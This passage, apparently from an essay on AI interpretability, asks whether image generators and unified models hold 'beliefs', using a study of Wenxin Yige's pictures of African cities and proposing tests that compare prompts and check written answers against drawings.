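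Uniformity means that the model represents what it treats as true in the same way across subjects, so that a probe trained on statements about geography also works on statements about chemistry. This is the hardest criterion to apply to a generator, because its training rewards pictures that fit their captions, whether the caption describes a horse or a unicorn, and doesn't require the network to record that only horses exist. A direction that worked for wealth in streets, houses and cars would be uniform in a weaker sense. It would show that the generator has a general representation of visible wealth, but not that it has a belief about any country's wealth.

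Use means that the representation affects what the model does. There is good evidence of this in generators, since changing their activations can change the picture in the expected way. But a belief normally affects more than one kind of behaviour. Results from unified models suggest that information which controls their answers often fails to control their drawings, so success at one task is poor evidence for a belief held by the whole system. People can have similar gaps, such as being able to find a friend's house but not give directions to it. A gap between two abilities therefore counts against a single shared belief, but does not rule out a narrower state that guides only the drawing.

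### Belief as shorthand

Many researchers who write that a generator "believes" something would be surprised to be asked about coherence. They may mean only that it reliably produces a certain kind of picture. On this view, the word is convenient shorthand and objecting to it is pedantic, since nobody is misled when people say that a satnav "thinks" the car is in a field.

Calling a generator's tendency a "belief" has some merit as shorthand. It is brief, and auditors can use it to predict future pictures and test those predictions without any theory of mind. But the tendency must be stable. If it disappears when "an individual" becomes "a person" in the prompt, or when someone lowers the guidance strength, it is too fragile to call a belief.

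The word "belief" also leads readers to make predictions about things other than pictures. Someone told that a generator believes Kenya is poor will expect it to give the same answer in text, if it can answer questions, and will expect a correction in one place to take effect everywhere. The experiments with invented characters and false labels show that such expectations often fail. "Belief" is harmless shorthand where a description of the pictures could replace it, but it misleads when an argument depends on the difference between the two. Ye's phrase "from Wenxin's perspective" is harmless as a heading for a table of labels, but it would mislead as evidence that the system understands economic development.

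### "The generator thinks African cities are underdeveloped"

Read as shorthand, this sentence means that prompts about cities in African countries usually produce streets that look underdeveloped. Ye's results moderately support that claim for Wenxin Yige in 2023, since fewer than half of the pictures for the African countries counted as developed. They don't show that the tendency is stable, because Ye used only one wording per country and never named a city.

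On the stricter reading, the generator has a state about the cities themselves that is at least partly accurate, fits with its other states and guides more than one kind of behaviour. Ye's percentages provide little evidence about this because the generator may have learned only about captioned photographs, as with the gravel roads in pictures of Nigeria.

An auditor could test whether a generator distinguishes a city from photographs of that city by comparing its pictures for two prompts, such as "a street chosen at random in Nairobi" and "a photograph of Nairobi from a charity appeal". If the two sets of pictures were indistinguishable, the test would provide no evidence that the generator makes this distinction. If they differed, the auditor would still have to check whether the words "charity appeal" add signs of poverty to pictures of any city, for instance by trying the same pair of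 prompts with Zurich.

A unified model allows a more direct test. Suppose it draws mostly unpaved streets for Nairobi but answers in writing that most streets in the centre are paved. The drawings would then conflict with its written answer, and it would be wrong to say that the model "thinks" the streets are unpaved. If it instead answered "unpaved", the auditor could teach it the correct fact through written questions alone, as in UniSandbox, and then ask for new pictures. Paved streets in the new pictures would be good evidence that one state had been guiding both the answers and the drawings. If the answers changed but the streets stayed unpaved, the model's written knowledge would not control how it draws Nairobi.
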